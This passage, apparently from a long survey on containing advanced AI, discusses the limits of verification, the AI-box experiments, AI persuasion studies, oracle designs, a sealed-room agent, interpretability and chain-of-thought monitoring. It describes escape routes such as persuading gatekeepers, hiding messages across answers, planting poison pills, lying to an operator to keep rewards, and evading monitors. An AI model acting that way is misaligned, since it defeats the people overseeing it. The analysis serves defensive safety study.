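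He also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed every violation he knew of. Unsafe behavior is rarely hidden in a random program, but an AI might write a program that did nothing unsafe until step 129. A gatekeeper that approved any program after a clean trial run would let this one through, while a gatekeeper that required a proof of safety would reject it, so the AI would gain nothing by writing it.

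A limit on running time makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit is reached. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. Without a time limit, a rule against revealing a secret is harder to check than a rule against a forbidden operation, because no method can confirm all the programs that obey it or all those that break it. This is a good reason to prove properties of the enclosure instead, as the seL4 team did.

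### Systems that change themselves

Some later papers claim that the limits extend further. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the theorems of Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Builders who rely on barriers can accept this, since they do not have to predict the AI's behaviour.

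Gumbau Mezquita considers an AI that rewrites itself. He uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program will stay safe after its next change. The argument is correct up to this point. He then concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

That does not follow. Suppose a program prints a whole number, each rewrite makes it print the next number up, and "safe" means printing any number except 5. A program that starts at 4 becomes unsafe after one rewrite, but one that starts at 6 stays safe however many times it is rewritten, and the proof takes one line. This example meets all the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem. As with the original paper, a result about all programs does not carry over to each one. Gumbau Mezquita mentions that builders could allow only a small,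 fixed set of changes, in which case his theorem may no longer apply.

### What the theorem means for a known design

The theorem does not by itself rule out judging a particular program whose design is known. How much knowing the design helps depends on what the builders want to predict. The theorem hardly matters for the enclosure, because people can write its software so that its behavior can be proved. An auditor like the one Friedenbach proposed, which must predict what the AI itself will do, has a harder task. The theorem does not rule out success, but the Goldbach machine shows that an auditor could have the complete design and still be unable to answer. The theorem matters most when the AI writes programs that people want to run outside the enclosure, because each program is new and nobody has chosen it for being easy to check.

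This favours builders who plan for verification from the start. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend combining components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties, instead of building an arbitrary AI and checking it afterwards. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that an agent may run forever even if the model inside it finishes every calculation, because the agent keeps feeding the model new inputs. Limiting how many times the agent can do this prevents it from running forever.

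Ordinary neural networks already meet the requirement, since they do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stop. The halting problem therefore does not prevent people from checking a network, in principle, by trying every input. But GPT-3 chooses from about 50,000 tokens and accepts 2,048 at a time, so it has more than 10<sup>9,600</sup> possible inputs. A computer that had tested a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>.

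## Getting useful answers out of a sealed system

Chalmers thought that leaving open even the one channel that carries answers defeats the purpose of sealing the system. He called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", because even watching a system lets information out, and a system that doesn't affect people is of no use to them. The builders therefore have to let the system affect the world, and they need a way to limit that effect to the help they wanted.

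### Alice

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that no such limit is possible. They accept that an AI buried in a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but it would be as useless as the sealed vault. If the AI may instead talk to one person, Alice, and through her produces technology no human could have invented, she will almost certainly have to do many things she does not understand. The AI can then act physically in the world through her.

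This can happen without the AI charming or deceiving Alice, because she may follow its instructions willingly and with everyone's permission. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people often mistake their argument for the claim that a clever enough AI could talk its way past any gatekeeper. They also believe that claim, but regard it as separate.

The argument depends on Alice being unable to tell what her actions will lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by advanced aliens who have a strong incentive to trick us. That seems right for a new kind of machine, but some useful answers are much easier to check. If Alice has forgotten the combination of her safe and the AI works it out, she can try it. She does not need to know how the AI found the number, and a wrong number leaves the safe shut. The value of a sealed system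 depends on how many of the answers people want can be checked this easily.

### Persuading the gatekeeper

An answer written in sentences also gives the system a chance to influence the person who reads it. The best-known evidence that a system could escape this way comes from Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, in which he played the AI. He recalls that one gatekeeper staked $20, while he staked nothing, and still let him out. He says he used no trick, such as offering the gatekeeper more than $20 to release him. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to the 2012 study of oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, reports that he was released in three of his five sessions.

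Five sessions give little evidence of how often gatekeepers would give in. The gatekeepers were volunteers and Yudkowsky played the AI every time, so the sessions were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three releases out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Because the transcripts are private, nobody else can study which arguments worked or try them on other people. The sessions do show that some people who intend to keep an AI in, and will lose money if they fail, let it out within a few hours. A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake than $20, but would also face a more persuasive opponent.

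*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and more open experiments, which compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to change someone's view on a question of British policy, and the person rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in these debates did better than the AI's average. In a separate test, people could give part of a real £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7.

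The most useful result for builders of containers is that the AI became less persuasive when the researchers made its replies slower and shorter. Normally it replied almost at once, with about 300 words. At the debaters' pace of about 50 words every minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims largely explained how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were true. A gatekeeper could easily impose the same limits. But the slower AI was still as good as a champion debater, and a superintelligence might get better results by choosing its 50 words more cleverly.

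Changing someone's view on a policy is also much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule, and nobody in these experiments had been told to resist. But participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims, so a gatekeeper's feeling that the system is being honest is weak evidence that it is. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from about 13 points to 2. That is reassuring about elections, but a gatekeeper who is persuaded only briefly may still connect the system to the outside world in that time.

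### Oracles with short answers

One response is to limit what the system can say. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* explains why oracles, which only answer questions, seemed worth studying even though they are not safe. Groups with opposed politics would disagree about what a safe independent AI should value, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. As further precautions, builders can restrict an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", erase its memory after each run, or put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one.

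Another precaution is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the answers, much as Friedenbach's auditor would check a random sample of a trace. But even if every sampled answer is correct, that is evidence only about questions of that kind. An oracle that can recognise which questions its owners cannot answer could answer the others honestly for years and still lie about those, which are the questions for which a superintelligence is most valuable.

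In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke made these ideas more exact. They assumed a worst case in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence values escape above everything else, and at least one possible answer would lead to its release. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance, so it cannot give the dangerous answer unless that answer is on the list.

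Safe answers can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose people are confident that no 5-bit message could be harmful, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can check each half separately, they can reward and shut down the first oracle before they start the second. But if they can check only the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. For the same reason, a single oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might spread a plan over a hundred harmless-looking replies.

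A short answer can also change the outcome it predicts. If an oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction come true. An oracle rewarded for correct predictions could then earn its reward by choosing which share rises.

### Predictions that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to influence readers and allows longer answers. Each answer has a small chance of "erasure", in which a machine hides it from everyone and scores it for accuracy once the outcome is known. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives no reward and is off before anyone reads the answer.

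Let *F* be the number people want to know, such as a company's profit, and *o* the oracle's answer. Let *I* be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = −*I* × (*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>.

The squared error is smallest, on average, when *o* is the expected value of *F*. Since the oracle is scored only when its prediction is erased, its best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the prediction. Readers' reactions don't affect the score, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them.

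Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. They assumed that publishing a prediction changes the result, to 70% of what the profit would have been plus 60% of the prediction. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody published anything. An oracle that earned its reward from published predictions would look for a number that comes true once people read it:

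*o* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*, so *o* = 10.5.

That prediction would be exactly right, and would have raised the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6 instead. Once people read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong because it leaves out its own effect on profit.

People who ask an oracle about future dangers hope to prevent them, which would make the prediction false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so people never have to give up a real answer.

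In the original design, somebody has to find out the truth whenever an erasure happens. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment without having seen the oracle's answer. With one question a day and a 1% chance of erasure, that means three or four tests a year. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and base its prediction on how they would react to the second oracle's answer.

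### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a theorem about a more ambitious kind of container, which holds a person as well as a computer. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the AI. The AI displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 after each message. Opening the door ends the session, which the paper calls an episode, and any remaining rewards are zero. The reason for thinking that the AI would not seek power is short:

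1. The AI chooses its messages to maximise its reward in the current episode only.
2. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens.
3. By then the rewards for the episode are final.
4. It therefore gains nothing from any plan to change the outside world.

The AI has to learn these facts, and it could learn something slightly different. All its experience fits equally well with its reward being the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it believes the second, it might expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

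Cohen and colleagues address this by making the AI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses *ℓ* units of memory starts with a weight proportional to *β<sup>ℓ</sup>*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, a model that needs 20 extra units starts with about a millionth of the weight. Tracking the outside world while the door is shut should take extra memory, so the AI should come to prefer models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

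They call a model benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on anything outside the room that the AI's actions in that episode have caused. Their theorem is that

lim<sub>*β*→0</sub> *P*(from some episode onwards, the AI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

A severe enough penalty on memory makes it arbitrarily likely that the AI will eventually lose interest in the outside world permanently. A companion theorem shows that the AI will also eventually earn at least as much reward as a human expert who guides it in the early episodes.

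The proof makes three assumptions: the true description of the world is among the models the AI considers, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one, and nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues support the memory assumption with data from ten simple control tasks, in which programs for larger environments tended to use larger networks, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

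Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem does not establish when the AI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate there, but they have not proved this. The AI they describe also could not be run, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, has the same limits.

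The second step of the argument also requires a room that no information can leave. The paper proposes a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around each layer and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If air leaks into the vacuum, explosives destroy everything, including the operator. The design assumes that information can travel only by light, gravitational waves, moving matter, or waves in matter such as sound. Cohen and colleagues even considered whether someone outside could track the operator's movements by the neutrinos his body blocks, and found that a person stops about one every few years.

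Critics of the design object that nobody can prove such a list complete. People can rule out a channel only under the physics they know, and a superintelligence may know better physics. Defenders can answer that there is very unlikely to be an undiscovered channel that a person or a computer could operate with so little energy, and that this AI has little reason to look for one. Its goal is a high score before the door opens, and the easiest way to get that is to influence the operator in front of it.

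That is also why its answers may be bad. The AI earns its reward by convincing the operator, and being correct helps only if he can tell. Suppose he describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs a doctor urgently. If the AI truthfully says yes, he will leave the room and the rewards will stop, so it does better to tell him he is fine. Cohen and colleagues think operators could cope with deception by trial and error. They could test a proposal outside, find that it fails, and return better informed, or use the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. This works for mistakes that people discover and survive. The operator might also leave with a false but very persuasive idea and spread it. The AI would not have intended that, but the theorem does not rule it out.

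### If the system pursues something else

The counterfactual oracle and the agent in the sealed room are safe only if they pursue the reward their designers defined. In Cohen and colleagues' paper, the AI does this by definition, because it is a mathematical procedure for maximising that reward. The builders of a trained network choose the reward used in training, but the network may learn to pursue something else, and whether they could find out is a hard question. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recognised that it is easier to train a system to behave safely than to write down a goal that would make it safe, but that a written goal is much easier to check than the result of training.

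The designs would fail in different ways if the system cared about something outside its enclosure:

| Design | What still protects people | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | It can give only answers on the list | Choose the listed answer that suits its own goal, or spread a message over many questions |
| Counterfactual oracle | Nobody reads the erased answers | Write every other answer to influence its readers |
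| Agent in a sealed room | Nothing leaves while the door is shut | Persuade the operator to act for it after he leaves |

The low-bandwidth oracle retains the most protection, because the list is part of the enclosure and works whatever the system's goals are. The counterfactual oracle loses its main protection. Poor scores after erasures might reveal the problem, but a system could avoid them by choosing, among accurate predictions, those whose effects would serve its goals. To rely on either reward-based design, builders would need to know the training objective and have good evidence that the learned program pursues it.

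### Answers that people can check

People need no such evidence if they can check the answer itself. Factoring is a simple example. Suppose Alice asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 1,022,117. If she tried to find them herself by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each further prime number, she would succeed on the 169th division. If the system answers 1,009 and 1,013, she needs one multiplication:

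1,009 × 1,013 = 1,009,000 + 13,117 = 1,022,117.

The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows enormously with the size of the number. Factoring a 617-digit product of two 309-digit primes by trying the primes in order would take more than 10<sup>305</sup> divisions. Much better methods exist, but no publicly known one would let ordinary computers finish in a reasonable time. Checking a proposed answer by long multiplication takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in less than a thousandth of a second.

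The check is equally reliable whether the system is honest, hostile or far more intelligent than Alice. It also leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Only one pair of primes is correct, so the system can choose only their order, and Alice can remove that choice by asking for the smaller prime first. If *N* different answers would pass the check, the system can hide up to log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits by choosing among them. It could also signal by refusing to answer, which would leak one bit per question. Noninterference proofs cover everything that leaves an enclosure except the permitted answers, and for questions like this one a simple check can cover those too.

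A correct answer can still do harm. For example, the factors of a large number may let someone break a bank's encryption. But the people asking can foresee this, because they chose the question and it has only one answer.

### A proof found in three days

Mathematical proofs extend the same idea to much harder questions. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced an AI-found proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since about 2008. Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input data than ordinary computers need, but most known examples rely on a hidden pattern in the data. The conjecture grew out of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's question of whether such a large advantage was possible for yes-or-no questions about random data.

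They reduced this to a statement about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four inputs, each 0 or 1:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*<sub>4</sub> + 0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>3</sub>.

The influence of an input is the average squared change in *f* when that input flips. Flipping *x*<sub>4</sub> always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*<sub>1</sub> changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that if a polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1 and vary by a reasonable amount, at least one input has a substantial influence, however many inputs there are. The new proof shows that this influence is at least roughly 1/*d*<sup>6</sup>, where *d* is the polynomial's degree, the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one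 term. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining input until it can predict the quantum computer's answer. It needs more reads than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

PSI's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had worked through it. Two mathematicians had announced a proof of the same conjecture seven years earlier. Aaronson reported in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, and Lean would have rejected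 a flawed step like that before a person had to find it.

People can rely on a check like this before anyone understands the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that almost no human had understood any of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for much of her career, compared the paper to the work of someone on psychedelics.

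A sealed system could work in the same way as PSI's, though PSI was not testing a container and its system drew on earlier work by human mathematicians. The builders could have Lean check the proof at the exit and let out only the verdict, which is a single bit. Mathematicians would learn only that the conjecture was true. They would have to make sure that the statement given to Lean matched the conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. To understand why the conjecture was true, they would have to read the proof, and a cautious gatekeeper would want to avoid letting out a long text by a superintelligence. A proof in Lean's formal language is less risky than an essay, though the system still chooses the names, the order of the steps and the line of argument.

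A certificate also doesn't show what a theorem means for the world. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. He added that it doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring.

### Drugs, machines and other tasks

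Suppose people ask a sealed system for a new drug against a particular cancer. They can state part of what they want exactly, such as that the molecule should attach to a certain protein, and they can test whether it does. They also want it to do nothing harmful, but they cannot list every harm it might do in every patient over a lifetime.

Clinical trials are the usual substitute for such a list. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Among a million patients, it could still harm hundreds. Doctors also assume that nobody designed the drug to pass the trial. A system trying to do harm could choose a molecule whose effects appear ten years later, or only in combination with something else. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls such traps in useful technology "poison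 pills".

Some machine designs are easier to check than others. Engineers can check an ordinary steel bridge because they understand steel and know how bridges fail, but they could not check a machine that relied on principles they had never seen. The more a design depends on the system's superior knowledge, the less people can check it, and the harder it is to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

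A sealed system could still do much useful work. It could prove theorems that people had already stated. It could make software faster, if it also proved that the new version always gives the same results as a version people already trust, although such a proof would not cover timing. It could draw up a railway timetable, since a simple program can check that no two trains need the same track at once. Many timetables would pass this check, so the system would have some room to hide a message in the one it chose. The builders could reduce that room by ranking the timetables the system offers in a fixed order and accepting only the first, or by having ordinary software make the minor choices.

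The system could also choose between options that people already consider acceptable. Suppose doctors give it a list of 1,024 approved medicines and ask which one they should test against a cancer. The answer is only 10 bits long, and the doctors then run an ordinary trial of a drug whose risks they largely know. To check whether the advice is any good, they could test a randomly picked medicine alongside the system's choice, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest for choosing research projects. A hostile system could waste the doctors' time or pick the medicine most likely to hurt these patients, but it could not give them a new poison.

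Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that AI companies want far more than this, and commercial pressure does push them to connect their systems to everything. The restriction is also a loss for medicine, since a system that can only choose from the list can't find a cure for cancer unless somebody has already made one.

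## Whether a trained system can be known well enough

When people cannot check an answer, they need evidence about the system that gave it. The builders of a trained network can read and change every weight, and they can record every number the network computes on its way to an answer. But Anthropic's interpretability researchers write of modern language models, on the front page of their *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

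A developer could instantly set any of GPT-3's weights to zero, but would not know which ones to choose to remove only its ability to add, because training determined their values.

### The white-box dispute

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", that access to an AI's weights is a great advantage. People cannot read or edit one another's brains, so parents and governments have to rely on rewards, punishments and persuasion. They called an AI a "white box" because its developers can adjust it directly. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

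The adjustment works as follows. Let *L* measure how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For each weight *w*, calculus gives the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how much *L* would rise if *w* rose slightly. Training then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces *L*:

*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. A single backward pass through GPT-3 gives all 175 billion derivatives, for about twice the arithmetic of running the model forwards. Somebody without access to the weights could only reward or punish the model's answers and hope that it changed in the right way.

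Nate Soares replied that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what they do. He counted access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thought interpretability research was too slow to make use of it. He also expected understanding to make AI more capable before it made AI safer, because anyone who sees how a network works will notice what is wasteful in it. And he doubted that a first theory of artificial minds would hold up when an AI first had a chance to overpower people, who could not revise the theory if it failed then. Physicists had tested Newton's mechanics for two centuries, and it still failed at high energies.

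Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the essay. He and Belrose had used "white box" to mean that training with derivatives controls a system better than rewards from outside do, even if the trainer has no idea how the system works. He said their point had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

The two sides also disagreed about whether training would remove hidden plans. Belrose and Pope thought it would, because the network could put the same weights to better use. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He also questioned whether the argument would apply to future AI unlike today's language models. Belrose replied that it would apply to any AI aligned with white-box training.

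The formula for training suggests that each side is right about some plans. Training will tend to remove a plan that makes the network worse at its training tasks. But if a group of weights has no effect on the network's output for any training example, its derivatives are all zero and the formula leaves those weights unchanged. A plan triggered only by something that never happened in training could therefore survive, though other pressures, such as the penalty on large weights that many developers use, may still shrink the weights behind it.

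Even if Pope is right about control, his argument does not help an auditor. Gradient-based training improves a system's behaviour in situations that people can set up and score. Someone designing a container wants to know what the system would do in other situations, and for that people have to be able to interpret its weights.

### From numbers to an explanation

Most of the units that researchers try to explain are neurons, which here means single numbers inside a network's feed-forward steps. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each layer. A neuron computes its activation from the list of numbers that reaches its layer. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the running total that later layers take as input.

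An investigation usually has three steps:

1. **Find a feature.** Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and look for an internal quantity that tracks something recognisable, for example a neuron that responds strongly to passages about Colorado.
2. **Trace how it combines with others.** They work out which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use what it adds.
3. **Intervene.** They switch it off or change its value, and see whether the model's output changes as their explanation predicts.

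Knowing what text a neuron responds to can be misleading without also knowing how the neuron affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a small Llama model that responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the Bible. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Bible passage concerns the Gospel writer John.

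The third step is to repeat the analysis on something meaningless and compare the results, which guards against explanations that only look right. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that responded to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that many interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Even some methods based on intervention have this fault, so they need the comparison too.

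### How much of a model researchers can describe

For several years, most researchers believed that studying single neurons was hopeless. The usual theory was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They then studied these features instead of the model itself.

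Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish that theory, argued against it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He calls the new figures preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

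In November, a more careful study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion weights. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on the few neurons that are strongly active at any moment.

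AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. In one test, another model given only a description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired.

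These are strong results for a model of this size, but they come from fairly favourable tests. A passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. The 73% applies to one neuron at a time, in the range where descriptions work best. And a small change in average loss can hide a large change in rare behaviour, as an escape attempt would be. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in a million, and switching off the weak activations ruins the model's predictions there, adding 10 units to a typical loss of about 2. The average loss then rises by only 0.00001 units, or 0.0005%.

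Other researchers disagree about how much has changed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' workings. Chris Potts of Stanford thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

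Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% may be compatible, because they may measure different things. Researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them together produce a plan. If each description has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that every description is right along a chain of reasoning through 20 neurons is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Real networks have many parallel routes, which can make an explanation more robust or much harder to follow.

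### Translating activity into words

Some researchers have given up on explaining the parts one by one and translate a model's whole internal state instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of activations *h* and writes a description in English. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct *h*. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction *ĥ*. With *h̄* as the average list of activations, the score is

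1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The trained translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

One test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line, the translation of its activity at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the resulting difference in activations to alter the model's state. The model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

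The method has also found real faults. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Translations of its activity suggested that it was fixated on the user being a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. In a pre-release audit, the translations also revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

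But the translations sometimes contain false statements. If a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a translation might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. These findings are useful to an investigator who has time to look for other evidence, but they would not be enough for an alarm that had to rely on the translations alone.

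A deeper weakness is that the training objective rewards a description only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, so the words need not mean what they appear to mean. The researchers keep the descriptions readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising departures from normal language. With a far more capable model, the two copies might still settle on descriptions that read like ordinary English but encode the real content in the choice of words. A score of 0.8 also means that a fifth of the variation is left untranslated, and nobody knows what it contains.

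In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. For years its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

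This falls short of the almost infallible lie detector that Friedenbach imagined. The nearest real counterpart to that detector helps investigators but is sometimes wrong.

### What a model writes while it reasons

The text that models write before they answer, often called the chain of thought, is an easier source of evidence because anyone can read it without knowing what the neurons do. A network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a long calculation has to continue over many tokens, with the written text serving as working memory. If planning an escape were hard enough to need this memory, a model would have to write down at least part of the plan.

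The evidence gets weaker as models learn to do more reasoning within each token. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A superintelligence might be able to plan something dangerous within a few tokens.

Developers can also spoil the evidence by training on it. If they penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to take the same shortcuts without mentioning them. Similarly, if they train a model until a monitor that reads its activations stops raising alarms, they may only have taught the model to reason in a form that the monitor cannot detect.

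### Proof by cases

Interpretability gives evidence, but a container's builders would prefer a proof. People can prove things about networks, as a very small one shows. It takes a number *x* and has two units, each of which is off when its input is negative:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*), *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>.

The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. A quick estimate fails. Each unit can reach 1, so taken separately they allow a total of 2. To do better, a verifier goes through the combinations of on and off:

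| First unit | Second unit | When it happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | *x* is above 0 | *x*, which is at most 1 |
| Off | On | *x* is below 0 | −*x*, which is at most 1 |
| Off | Off | *x* is 0 | 0 |
| On | On | Never | None |

Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula, which is quick to check, and the property holds in all of them. The difficulty is that a network with *n* such units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, which is 1,024 for ten units, about a billion for thirty, and about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300.

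Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a method that solved it quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle. For inputs that are each 0 or 1, for instance, the formula

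1 − max(0, 1 − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>)

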